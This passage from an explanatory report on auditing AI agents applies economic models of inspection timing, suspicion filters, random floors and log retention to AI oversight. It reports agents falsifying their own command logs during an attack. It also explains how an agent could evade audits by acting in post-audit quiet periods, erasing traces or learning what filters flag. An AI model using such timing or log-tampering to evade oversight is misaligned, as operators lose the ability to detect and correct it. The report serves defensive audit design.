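Missed violations also lengthen the delays in the 30-day example. If each audit independently misses half of them, the average delay for an ordinary fault rises from 15 to 45 days with fixed dates and from 30 to 60 with a constant hazard rate. The delays could be longer in practice, since an auditor who doesn't recognise a kind of violation in March will probably not recognise it in April either.

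### When predictable inspections are better

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, the economists Ball and Knoepfle (2023) find that the schedule needing the fewest inspections to keep a worker honest depends on what the work is for.

In the model, a worker on a long project secretly works or shirks at each moment. Work can bring a breakthrough, which completes the project, and shirking can bring a breakdown, which destroys it. The employer commits in advance to a schedule of inspections, each of which costs the same. Any inspection can reveal earlier shirking, in which case the employer ends the project. The worker gains from keeping the project going, but would shirk without inspections.

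The employer should inspect at regular intervals if work mainly speeds up successes, as in research, and at random with a constant hazard rate if it mainly prevents breakdowns, as in guarding a nuclear plant.

An inspection can catch a shirking worker only if the project still exists when it takes place. A guard who neglects a plant may cause a disaster that ends the project before an inspection six months away, so that inspection is a weak deterrent. The guard must always face some chance of an inspection soon, because a guard who knew the risk had passed would stop working. A researcher who shirks, however, delays the discovery that would end the project. A distant inspection is then quite likely to take place, and regular dates deter shirking with the fewest inspections.

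Let *r* be the rate at which both sides discount the future, *G* the rate of breakthroughs while the worker works, and *B* the rate of breakdowns while the worker shirks. The expected cost of an inspection planned for time *t* is proportional to e^(−(*G* + *r*)*t*), since the employer discounts the cost and pays it only if the project lasts that long. For a worker who shirks, the threat of that inspection is proportional to e^(−(*B* + *r*)*t*). If *B* is larger than *G*, the threat falls steeply at first relative to the cost and then flattens out, so a mixture of early and late dates deters more than a single date with the same expected cost. If *G* is larger, the single date deters more. If the two rates are equal, both schedules deter equally, much as fixed and random audits were equally good against a well-timed violation whose harm grew steadily.

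Write *W* for the worker's expected payoff from always working and *S* for the payoff from always shirking without inspections. When *B* is larger than *G*, the longest fixed interval *T* that keeps the worker honest satisfies

e^(−(*B* + *r*)*T*) = (*S* − *W*)/*S*

while the lowest constant hazard rate that does so is (*B* + *r*)(*S* − *W*)/*W*.

In one of the paper's examples, *G* + *r* is 1, *B* + *r* is 2, *S* is 2 and *W* is 1.25. If the unit of time is 100 days, the employer needs to inspect every 49 days on a fixed schedule, or every 83 days on average at random times. The random inspections cost about 24% less over the life of the project.

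Most office agents do both kinds of work. An agent resembles the researcher when it searches for a faster algorithm and the guard when it manages access to a payment system. The theory also assumes that the worker loses something when the project ends, which may not be true of an AI.

### A quiet period after each audit

Ball and Knoepfle then suppose that shirking does not always leave evidence at once, and that an inspection is more likely to find evidence the longer the shirking lasts. A worker who has just passed one inspection will therefore probably pass another a few days later, so closely spaced inspections are wasteful.

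This makes regular inspections more attractive. If evidence accumulates slowly enough, they are best even when the work prevents breakdowns. If it accumulates faster, the best schedule for such work combines regular and random inspections. The employer waits for a set period after each inspection, then either inspects immediately, with a certain probability, or inspects at a random time governed by a constant hazard rate. The next inspection starts a new waiting period.

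Suppose shirking leaves its first evidence after 20 days on average, and the other values are as before. The quiet period then lasts 36 days and ends with a 68% chance of an inspection. If none happens, the average further wait is 45 days. Inspections are about 50 days apart on average, compared with 83 when they were perfect, because the employer must make up for their lower accuracy.

A schedule like this could suit an agent that reconciles accounts. If the agent is careless in the first week after an audit, the evidence stays in the logs, and auditors who wait a few weeks have more to find. The gap between audits does little harm because a later audit can still discover what happened during it, and an agent that cares about staying in service therefore has a reason to behave from the start.

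The same quiet period gives an agent time to complete a fast, irreversible act before anyone checks. An agent that needs ten days can start just after an audit and finish 26 days before the next one. That audit may find perfect evidence of what the agent did, but the operator can no longer prevent the harm. The threat of later discovery also will not deter an agent that will have achieved its goal by then.

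Quiet periods are also risky when evidence can disappear. Ball and Knoepfle consider a worker who can erase traces of past shirking by working well for a while, like a student who crams before an exam. If the traces disappear quickly enough, the only optimal schedule is one with a constant hazard rate. In the 20-day example, this happens when evidence lasts less than about 17 days on average after the worker stops shirking. An operator whose agent can tidy up its own files should therefore avoid predictable gaps between audits, even if the violations are slow.

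### Auditing to learn and auditing to deter

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) arrives at a similar mixed schedule for a different reason. It models a firm whose quality shifts between high and low, depending partly on chance and partly on the firm's effort. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and inspections reveal its actual quality. The regulator wants to keep the firm trying, but may also want the information itself, for instance to steer students towards better schools.

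If the regulator cares only about effort, it should inspect at random times, with a constant hazard rate. A fixed schedule has to be frequent enough to motivate the firm just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, which makes it more frequent than necessary the rest of the time. With plausible values for how long quality lasts and how much effort costs, a regulator might need fixed inspections every 35 days but random ones only every 50 days on average.

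If the regulator mainly wants information, periodic reviews are better. The regulator learns little from a second inspection the day after the first, because quality has probably not changed. When both aims matter, the best schedule can rule out inspections for a set period after each one. The regulator then inspects with some probability at the end of that period and, if it doesn't, inspects at random with a constant hazard rate.

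The two papers seem to disagree about safety. Ball and Knoepfle recommend random inspections for someone who guards a nuclear plant, while Varas and colleagues illustrate periodic inspections with aircraft maintenance checks, which come after a set number of flight hours. The cases differ because a guard may change their behavior to suit the inspection schedule, whereas metal fatigue doesn't depend on it. Auditing an agent for unintended errors is more like checking an aircraft, while auditing it for scheming is more like inspecting the guard.

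The models also differ in how past shirking affects present incentives. In the model of Varas and colleagues, past neglect does not change how much the firm gains from effort today. In Ball and Knoepfle's main model, evidence of shirking never disappears, so a worker who has already left some has less reason to behave. A permanent log resembles Ball and Knoepfle's model. An audit that checks only the current state of a system, such as who has access to which files today, is closer to the model of Varas and colleagues, because the agent can fix problems before the auditor looks. The case for random dates is stronger for audits of this kind.

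Regular inspections can also be the best choice when the inspected party is required to report its own lapses. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspector does best to inspect periodically and pause while the other party admits to being out of compliance. Operators who ask agents to report their own mistakes could try something similar, though they could not rely on reports from an agent that hides its violations.

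Varas and colleagues suggest an easy way to run the mixed schedule for an operator with many agents. The operator keeps one list of recently audited agents, which it leaves alone for a set time, and a second list from which it picks agents to audit at random. When an agent's time on the first list runs out, the operator either audits it or moves it to the second. Agents that could do serious harm during that time should go straight back to the second list after an audit.

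### How long to keep logs, and who can change them

A look-back audit can cover only the period for which records still exist. If audits happen every 30 days, the logs have to last 30 days plus the time the auditors need to read them. If audits happen at random with a constant hazard rate and the same 30-day average gap, the logs have to last much longer, because about one gap in 20 exceeds 90 days.

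| How long the operator keeps logs | Share of actions whose records disappear before the next audit, at one random audit per 30 days |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% |
| 60 days | 14% |
| 90 days | 5% |
| 138 days | 1% |

These periods are minimums. Auditors may need older records to recognise a slow pattern, or to search again for something they missed. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the evidence of its January break-in would have been gone by the end of April, months before the company noticed the break-in. For the agent in the example, keeping everything for the whole deployment is a sensible default. At 10 kilobytes per action, a year's log takes up about 10 gigabytes, and storing it costs far less than the auditors' time. The operator may have to delete some logs earlier because they contain personal data.

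A transcript alone may not be enough to reconstruct what happened. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, their staff spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The attack was also so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An operator can make such investigations easier by keeping the exact model version, the instructions in force at the time and the records of the systems the agent worked on.

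The agent should not be able to alter any of this. During that attack, OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own commands, so a log that an agent writes about itself is weak evidence. A separate system should record each action as it happens and send a copy to storage where the agent cannot edit or delete it. The team that runs the agent should not be able to change the copy either, since its managers may have reasons to hide a mistake. Auditors can then compare a sample of the log with outside records, such as bank statements or a mail server's list of sent messages.

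### Matching the interval to the harm

Before choosing audit dates, the operator should estimate how long each serious kind of violation would take and how long afterwards someone could still reverse it. If this total is longer than the shortest interval at which the operator can audit, regular audits will always come in time, provided that they find the violation. If the total is days or weeks shorter than that interval, random dates give the operator some chance of auditing in time. If the total is only an hour, even random audits at a constant hazard rate of one per 30 days have only about a 0.14% chance of helping, so the operator has to prevent the violation by other means, such as withholding the necessary permission or requiring a person's approval.

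The operator can sometimes extend the time in which an audit can prevent permanent harm. If an agent deletes a database, the harm becomes permanent when the last good backup expires. With 14 days of backups, audits at a constant hazard rate averaging one a month have a 37% chance of occurring before then. With 60 days the chance is 86%, and fixed monthly audits would always come in time. Keeping backups longer or delaying large payments may therefore prevent more harm than adding audits.

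An 82-hour audit takes one full-time auditor about two weeks, so a ten-day violation could be over before the auditor reaches the relevant records. Reading the most recent records first or assigning two auditors helps.

Operators who want random audit dates without very long gaps can set a maximum gap. Suppose an operator audits with a chance of about 1 in 38 each day, and always audits once 60 days have passed since the last one. The operator still averages one audit per 30 days. The average delay for an ordinary fault falls from 30 to 22 days, and no record waits more than 60 days for an audit to begin. However, the chance of catching a ten-day violation that starts just after an audit drops from 28% to about 23%. Many operators would find this trade worthwhile, since most faults are probably careless rather than strategic.

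When the same auditors cover several agents, they should audit the riskier ones more often, but not in direct proportion to the risk. For faults that begin at a constant rate and do the same harm each day they go undetected, Viscolani's results imply that the best audit rate is proportional to the square root of the product of the fault rate and the daily harm. If two agents have the same fault rate but one's faults do four times as much harm per day, that agent should be audited twice as often.

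## Letting suspicion decide what to audit

The schedules described so far set audits by date or at random, regardless of what the agent has been doing. Suspicion-triggered review instead uses the agent's own records to choose what people audit. This can make each hour of auditing far more productive, as long as the filter that flags suspicious records detects misconduct.

### How a flag becomes an audit

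An automated filter scores each action by how suspicious it looks. The filter may be a set of rules, which might flag every payment to a new account, or a language model that rates the action in context. The operator sets a threshold, and people review every action that scores above it. When a reviewer finds a violation, the auditors widen the search, perhaps by reading the rest of that session and then looking for similar actions elsewhere in the logs. The operator must keep some auditing hours in reserve for this.

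OpenAI monitors its own coding agents in this way. IT Brief UK reports that the company's system checked tens of millions of agent sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. On these figures, the teams had to review no more than about one session in 10,000.

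### What a good filter gains

If a filter flags 1% of honest actions, it produces about 10,000 flags in the running example, and people can review 4,000 of them, or 40%. If the filter flags a certain kind of bad action 80% of the time, a single action of that kind has a 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 chance of review. Under random auditing the chance is 0.004, so the filter makes review 80 times as likely.

The advantage of auditing flagged actions over random ones is clearest when violations are rare. If 100 of the million actions are bad, 4,000 random reviews will find 0.4 of them on average, while 4,000 reviews of flagged actions will find about 32.

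More generally, let *d* be the share of bad actions that the filter marks, *f* the share of honest actions that it marks, *N* the number of actions and *R* the number of reviews. When there are more flags than reviews and bad actions are rare, a bad action's chance of review is about

*d* × *R* / (*f* × *N*)

Random auditing gives a bad action a chance of *R*/*N* of being reviewed, so the filter improves its chance by a factor of *d*/*f*. Until reviewers can read every flag, hiring more of them raises both chances in the same proportion, and only a filter that better separates bad actions from honest ones can increase the advantage. Once they can read every flag, the filter gives a bad action a chance of *d* of being reviewed.

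Targeting has produced large gains in other fields. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's search for homes that landlords had illegally divided into smaller units, which creates a fire hazard. When inspectors followed up the complaints they thought most serious, 13% of cases were bad enough for an order to vacate the building. After the city's analysts combined data from several departments to predict where the worst conditions were, the share rose above 70%. That figure covers only the buildings inspectors visited, so it does not show how many dangerous ones the predictions missed.

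### What the random floor costs and saves

If the filter marks bad actions as often as honest ones, *d*/*f* is 1 and a bad action has a 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 chance of review, the same as under random auditing. If the filter marks only 0.1% of bad actions, the chance falls to 0.0004, a tenth of what it would be under random auditing, because honest actions fill the review queue.

A filter could perform this badly if nobody foresaw the kind of violation. One that flags large payments, for example, will miss an agent that sends a small sum to the wrong account every day. A scheming model that had worked out what gets flagged could cause the same failure on purpose.

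The operator can protect itself with a *random floor*, a part of the budget reserved for random audits regardless of suspicion score. Suppose it uses 3,000 reviews on flagged actions and 1,000 on actions drawn at random. A bad action that the filter flags 80% of the time then has a 24% chance of review, down from 32% if all 4,000 reviews went to flagged actions. If the filter flags such actions only 0.1% of the time, the chance rises from 0.04% to 0.13%.

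For a single violation this is a bad trade-off, since the operator loses eight percentage points in the good case and gains less than a tenth of a point in the bad one. The floor is much more useful against repeated violations. The table shows the chance that reviewers read at least one bad action.

| Bad actions in the year | Share the filter marks | 4,000 triggered reviews | 3,000 triggered, 1,000 random | 4,000 random reviews |
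|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 98% | 94% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 73% | 98% |
| 1,000 | None | 0% | 63% | 98% |

The 33% figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the flags as independent. A filter that passes one false invoice will usually pass the next one made in the same way.

Whether the floor is worthwhile depends on which dangers the operator considers likely. Suppose it worries about two equally harmful dangers, a single violation that the filter would mark 80% of the time and a series of 1,000 violations that the filter would never mark. A floor of 1,000 reviews is worthwhile if the operator puts the odds of the unmarked series at more than about 11%, and few operators know their filters well enough to rule out odds that high.

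### Targeted and random inspections in India

The best field evidence on targeting comes from factory inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator that normally chose which plants to inspect. They roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants improved only slightly.

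*More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains why. The extra visits found many more plants emitting one or two times the legal limit, but no additional plants emitting five or ten times the limit. The regulator had already been visiting the worst polluters often. It also punished only extreme violations, so an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day.

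When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how plants respond to inspections, because the experiment did not replace targeted visits with random ones.

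A threefold gain is much smaller than the factor of 80 in the running example. The two numbers measure different things, but real inspectors often work with poor information, as the Indian regulator did. It judged each plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of visits of about half an hour, and missed most of what the plants emitted.

The experiment is also relevant to an AI operator considering a minimum rate of random audits, because it added random inspections to a system that already relied on targeting. The extra inspections did not uncover a group of extreme polluters that the regulator had missed, which suggests its watch list was fairly complete. They also did little to deter pollution, but random audits might deter more if the operator acts on small violations as well as large ones.

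A factory can't mislead a system that targets audits as easily as an AI agent can. Regulators can learn over the years which plants pollute, but an agent that made a false payment yesterday may do nothing unusual today.

### Using software to read the flags

An operator can put a language model between the filter and the human auditors, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review transcripts that an automated scan had flagged. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested how much such a system misses when a low-compute filter selects what the language model reviews.

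The filter, called a gate, is a set of rules that selects actions for the model to examine before they take effect. Some rules match a single action, such as a particular type of command. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending data out. A second language model wrote the rules and revised them over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and safe runs that it had wrongly flagged.

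Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Agents had done something unsafe in 81 of the runs.

| What the language model examined | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Examinations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Actions selected by the original gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
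| Actions selected by the revised gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The revised gate cut the number of examinations by about 71% and reduced detection by about nine percentage points. The revisions also changed the language model's instructions, so better selection does not explain all of the improvement over the original gate.

Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated system missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action. One was a software upgrade, one was a command outside the gate's list of keywords, and one was a final report that no rule covered. The other two were clicks in a web browser, which the log recorded only by number, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the remaining five runs, the language model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules would help only with the runs in which the gate skipped the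 action, because the other five require better judgement by the language model.

The detection rates may be inflated because Zhang and colleagues counted a request as a detection whenever the language model's provider blocked it over harmful material in the records. Blocked requests make up 14 of the gated system's 59 detections. If blocked requests are not counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% for the gated system and 64.2% for full auditing. The agents' runs were also recorded before the gate existed, so the test can't show how well the gate would work against a model trying to avoid it.

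Even this system would leave people with too much to read. If the example agent's million actions came in runs of about eight, it would produce some 123,000 runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, the system would flag about 7,200 runs that had nothing wrong in them. Reviewing these at 15 minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, which is more than the 1,000 hours the operator has.

The operator can also direct audits to the places where a missed error would do the most damage, whether or not anything there looks suspicious. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, developed this idea for systems in which several agents build on one another's work. Each piece of output gets a weight:

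weight = rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it)

If nine later outputs depend on the work of an agent whose last audit was five rounds ago, the weight is 5 × 10 = 50. If one output depends on the work of an agent that passed an audit in the last round, the weight is 2. A program then places a fixed number of audits where they will most limit the spread of unchecked material.

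Wang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of coordination tasks, again with language models as auditors. The agents scored 0.82 on average when none was malicious. Malicious agents reduced the score to 0.44 without auditing, and the selected audits brought it back to 0.82. Inspecting the agents in every round raised the score to 0.84 but took about a fifth more computation.

For an office agent, a similar rule would prioritise something like a supplier list that the agent maintains and many later payments rely on. The rule doesn't need a filter that can recognise misconduct. But an agent that knew the rule and its own audit history could predict what would be audited next. The operator could reduce this risk by choosing what to audit at random, using the weights to set the probabilities.

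### When past findings decide where to look

Operators tend to audit more where earlier audits found problems and less where they found none. Che and colleagues study this habit in a model where risk alternates between high and low without the inspector's knowledge. Violations are possible only when risk is high, for instance while a new accounting loophole is circulating.

The inspector learns about the current risk only by monitoring. A detected violation proves that the risk is high, and a period of monitoring without a detection makes a high risk less likely. If the inspector stops monitoring, its estimate of the risk drifts back to the long-run average, because conditions may have changed.

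Che and colleagues compare an inspector who ignores past findings with one who monitors whenever the latest estimate makes monitoring immediately worthwhile. In the long run, the two do equally well.

Suppose, for example, that the risk is high half the time, each spell of high or low risk lasts one period on average, and a period of high risk brings four violations that each cost 1 if undetected. Monitoring everything costs 1.5 per period, so it is worthwhile when the probability of high risk is above 1.5/4, or 37.5%. An inspector who ignores the findings always assumes a probability of 50%, and so always monitors, at a cost of 1.5 per period.

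The other inspector monitors fully until the estimate drops to 37.5%, then about 27% of the time, which keeps the estimate at that level until the next detection. At 37.5%, the expected harm from leaving violations alone is 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 per period, exactly what full monitoring costs, so the reduced monitoring saves nothing. It would save money only if the estimate fell further, which would require more monitoring than this inspector considers worthwhile.

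An inspector who also values the information does better by continuing to monitor below 37.5%, and so learns when conditions are safe enough to leave alone and when they have become dangerous again. If violators respond to the risk of detection, this extra monitoring also reduces violations. The benefit disappears if violators can see the inspector's findings, so an operator should keep audit results where the agent can't read them.

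Che and colleagues also find that data can become useful to the short-sighted inspector if enough violations come to light without monitoring, for example through whistleblowers. An AI operator may hear about violations from customers who complain or suppliers who notice a wrong payment. Such reports can justify a smaller random floor for violations that outsiders would notice, but not for those that no victim would notice.

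The model assumes a large population of violators, each of whom decides once and ignores the effect on later monitoring. This is closer to an agent whose sessions share no memory than to an AI with a plan for the whole year. Stale information is a problem in both cases. If audits of an agent's travel bookings find nothing and the operator stops checking them, the operator will have no way of knowing when a change in the booking system introduces a fault.

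### Overflowing queues and raised thresholds

In the running example, the filter produces about 27 flags a day and people read 11. If they always take the oldest flag, by the end of December they will be reading flags from late May. A violation flagged in the autumn would not be read until the following year. Reviewers could try to clear the queue by spending six minutes on each flag instead of 15, but they would probably miss more violations.

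An operator can catch the problem early by tracking the age of the oldest unread flag, the share of flags that nobody reads and the average time per review. If there are more flags than reviewers can read, the operator should choose which to read by score or at random, and record the rest as unread. The number of flags can also change suddenly. If a new file format makes the filter mark 2% of honest actions instead of 1%, a bad action's chance of review falls from 32% to 16%, even if reviewers read as many flags as before.

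Raising the threshold can help. Suppose a stricter threshold produces only 4,000 flags and still marks 60% of bad actions. People can read every flag, so the chance that a bad action is reviewed rises from 32% to 60%. But the operator needs to know that 60% figure, and can learn it only by checking actions that score below the new threshold.

U.S. Bank used software to look for signs of money laundering in customers' transactions and send alerts for investigation. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that the bank capped the number of alerts to suit the size of its staff. The bank had only 32 investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FinCEN noted in a later case against one of the bank's executives that this was too few to review even the reduced number of alerts.

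The bank had evidence that the caps were causing it to miss violations. From 2007 to April 2012, its staff sampled transactions below the alert limits and found a significant amount of suspicious activity, according to the law firm Steptoe. Ncontracts, a vendor of compliance software, writes that the bank should have reported between 30% and 80% of the sampled transactions to the authorities, and that the executive in charge ended the tests and left the caps in place. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million in 2018.

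The tests below the limit worked, but management handled the results badly. An operator can guard against this by giving such results to someone who does not control the audit budget and requiring a written reason for every change to the threshold.

An overloaded audit team may also lose its power to deter. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has enough capacity to carry out audits. Each period without an audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is overstretched. Suppose a capable inspector audits in half of all periods and an overstretched one in a tenth. If the firm at first considers both equally likely, it expects a 30% chance of an audit in the first period. After five periods without one, it is 95% sure that the inspector is overstretched and expects only a 12% chance of an audit in the next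 period.

Under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads a strategic firm to break the rules, even when the inspector is capable and trying as hard as it can. A completed audit improves the inspector's reputation even if it finds nothing. Lukyanov warns that the run needed to guarantee this violation can be very long when the firm is patient. The effect also occurs only if the firm can see which audits take place, so an operator can avoid it by hiding from the agent which flags people have read.

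### Measuring what the filter misses

Reviews of flagged actions show how often the filter raises false alarms, but they give no information about the bad actions it lets through. OpenAI compared its monitor with reports from employees, and according to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged every interaction they reported. This is a useful check, but employees mostly report conspicuous cases, which a filter is also likely to catch.

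Random audits of unflagged actions give a fairer estimate of the share of bad actions the filter catches. Suppose auditors read 3,000 of the 10,000 flagged actions and find 30 bad ones, which suggests about 100 in all 10,000. They also read 1,000 actions drawn at random from the 990,000 that the filter passed, and find one bad action. Each action in that sample represents 990, so the best estimate is that the filter missed 990 bad actions and flagged only 100 out of 1,090, or 9%.

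A single finding gives only a rough estimate of how many violations the filter missed. The 95% range runs from about 25 to 5,500, so the filter might mark anywhere from 80% of bad actions to 2%. Still, the operator learns that there is a kind of violation the filter doesn't recognise, and the auditors can search the logs for more of the same.

If the 1,000 random reviews find no violations, the filter could still have missed nearly 3,000, by the rule of three. To show that it had missed no more than 25, and so had marked at least 80% of the bad actions, the operator would need about 119,000 clean reviews, or 30,000 hours. A practical number of random reviews can therefore expose a filter that misses common violations, but can't prove that it catches rare ones.

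To test the filter on rare violations, the operator's staff can create records of known misconduct, mix them into the log and count how many the filter marks. A hundred planted cases give a reasonable estimate of how well the filter catches those kinds of violation, but they cannot cover kinds the staff haven't thought of.

The operator can also get more from its random reviews by sampling actions with some scores more heavily than others. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged actions score just below the threshold. The operator could draw 500 reviews from these and 500 from the other 950,000. Each bad action found in the first group would count as 80 bad actions in the estimate, and each one found in the second would count as 1,900. This makes the estimate more precise near the threshold, where a small change to the threshold might help, and still gives every action some chance of review.

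Reviewers should not know whether a case came from the filter or the random draw, because they may read an action less carefully if they expect it to be harmless. The operator should also spread the random reviews over the whole year, since a filter that worked in March may fail after the agent gets a new tool in June.

Violations found at random are useful for improving the filter, but once the operator has used them this way, it can no longer use them to measure how well the filter works. The gated system that Zhang and colleagues built detected 95.0% of unsafe runs in the data used to revise it, but only 72.8% in tasks it had not encountered. After revising the filter, the operator therefore needs new random reviews to find out what the revised version misses.

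## When to announce or concentrate audits

Random audits spread over a whole year protect every period a little, but on a small budget they may be too sparse to deter anyone. An inspector can sometimes prevent more violations by concentrating the audits in part of the year and announcing which part.

### The deterrence threshold

Consider a violator that gains 1 each time it gets away with a violation and loses 4 each time an auditor catches it. If the chance of an audit in a period is *p*, and audits never miss, a violation gains it on average

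(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*

This is positive when *p* is below 20% and negative when *p* is above it, so any audit probability over 20% deters the violator.

Suppose the operator can audit only 10% of periods. If it spreads the audits evenly, each violation gains the violator 0.5 on average, so the violator breaks the rules in every period. If the operator instead announces that all the audits will fall in a set of slightly less than half of the periods, the chance of an audit in those periods rises just above the 20% threshold, and the violator follows the rules in them. The same number of audits then prevents nearly half of the violations.

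If the violator loses *b* when caught, the threshold is 1/(1 + *b*).

| Loss if caught (*b*) | Audit probability needed | Share of periods that a 10% budget can protect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% |

If auditors miss half of all violations, the probability needed doubles and the budget protects half as many periods.

An operator that overestimates *b* can also deter nothing. If the loss is really 3, the threshold is 25%, and audits at 21% have no effect. Auditing a third of the periods at 30% would protect fewer periods but leave some room for error in the estimate of *b*.

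### Telling drivers where the police are

The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that predictable checks can work better than secret ones when checking is expensive. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), sets out the model with an example about speeding.

A road has *Z* miles, and each of *G* police officers can watch one mile. Speeding is worth *V* per mile to a driver, and the fine is *K*. If the officers hide at random, the expected fine per mile is *K* × *G*/*Z*. When this is less than *V*, drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce where the officers are, drivers slow down on those *G* miles, provided that *K* is larger than *V*. Announcing is therefore better when

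*K* × *G*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

If there are enough officers, or the fine is high enough, the expected fine exceeds *V* and keeping the officers' locations secret stops speeding on the whole road. Announcing the locations would then be a mistake, because drivers would speed wherever there was no officer.

The example above meets Lazear's condition for announcing. *V* is 1 and *K* is 5, because a driver who pays the fine still gains 1 from speeding and so loses 4 overall. With officers on 10% of the road, the expected fine is 0.5, which is less than *V*. In the simplest version of the model, an officer watches every announced mile, which protects only 10% of the road. Announcing a longer stretch and watching a fifth of it at random protects almost half the road.

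Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard may give up if anything could be on the test, so teachers should tell them what to study. Stronger students learn more when the test could cover the whole subject.

In the tax version of the model, a tax authority with few auditors prevents more cheating by announcing which deductions it will check. But it collects more money by keeping the list secret, because people then cheat on everything and some of them pay fines. An AI operator faces a similar choice between preventing violations and finding them. In 100 periods with 10 secret audits, the violator in the example breaks the rules 100 times and the auditors catch it 10 times. With the announced schedule, it breaks the rules about 52 times and the auditors never catch it.

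### The theory of random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out when police should treat otherwise identical people differently. A crackdown here means heavier policing of an arbitrarily chosen group that knows about it beforehand.

In their simplest example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes and the other half do unless they are certain the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, they deter nobody, and 50 people commit crimes. But suppose half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, only the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes.

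In the general model, people gain different amounts from crime. If each increase in policing deters fewer people than the last, the police should check everyone at the same rate. A crackdown, which checks one group more often than the rest, can do better where each increase deters more people than the last, for example because many people are deterred at about the same checking rate. The police never need more than two groups. If their budget grows while a crackdown is the best policy, they should enlarge the heavily policed group and keep both checking rates unchanged.

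Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced a section of highway and a six-hour period, but hid the radar's exact position, the direction it covered and the hours it would run. On the two major highways, a driver on an announced section had about a 20% to 24% chance of passing the radar, compared with 1% or 2% at other times.

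After adjusting for traffic, season and similar factors, announcements cut the share of drivers who were speeding by an estimated 5% to 16% on one highway and 8% to 10% on the other. Most speeders kept speeding, so the checks clearly hadn't crossed a single deterrence threshold shared by all drivers. The police did behave roughly as the theory recommends. When they could issue many more tickets, they announced 337 checks a year instead of 66, with about the same chance of detection at each.

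### Violations that can move

The theory assumes that people can't easily leave the heavily policed group. Citizens can't change their eye colour. The Belgian drivers could avoid an announced highway only by taking slow country roads or travelling hours earlier or later, while obeying the limit added about three minutes to their trip.

Suppose an AI agent intends to copy a customer database once and can do it in any week. If the operator spreads audits equally across weeks, it has a 10% chance of catching the theft, and the agent's expected gain is 0.5. If the operator announces that it will audit only in odd-numbered weeks, the agent waits for an even-numbered week, which raises its expected gain to 1 and reduces the chance of catching it to zero.

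Other violations depend on the task. An agent might skip a tedious identity check whenever it thinks nobody will notice. Doing the check properly this week doesn't make it skip more checks next week, so deterring it in half the weeks halves the number of skipped checks.

Suppose the agent would commit 100 violations, and a share *m* of those deterred by a crackdown would move to the unaudited half. The crackdown leaves about 50 + 50*m* violations, all undetected. Spreading audits evenly leaves all 100 violations, but auditors catch 10, so 90 go undetected. The crackdown therefore leaves fewer undetected violations if *m* is below 80%. But this calculation counts all violations equally, and stealing one database can do more harm than skipping checks for a year. An operator should use announced crackdowns only for minor violations tied to particular tasks, and continue random, secret audits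 everywhere else.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan that tested how offenders respond when checks stay in one place. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 223 police stations to different strategies. Of these, 76 ran no campaign, and the other 147 set up roadside alcohol checks one to three evenings a week for one to three months.

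Each station's chief chose the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then always used the best one, while others moved among the three in a random order. Police checks for drunk drivers had been extremely rare before the campaign. Surveyors visited stations that had no campaign on 925 nights and saw police running a check only seven times.

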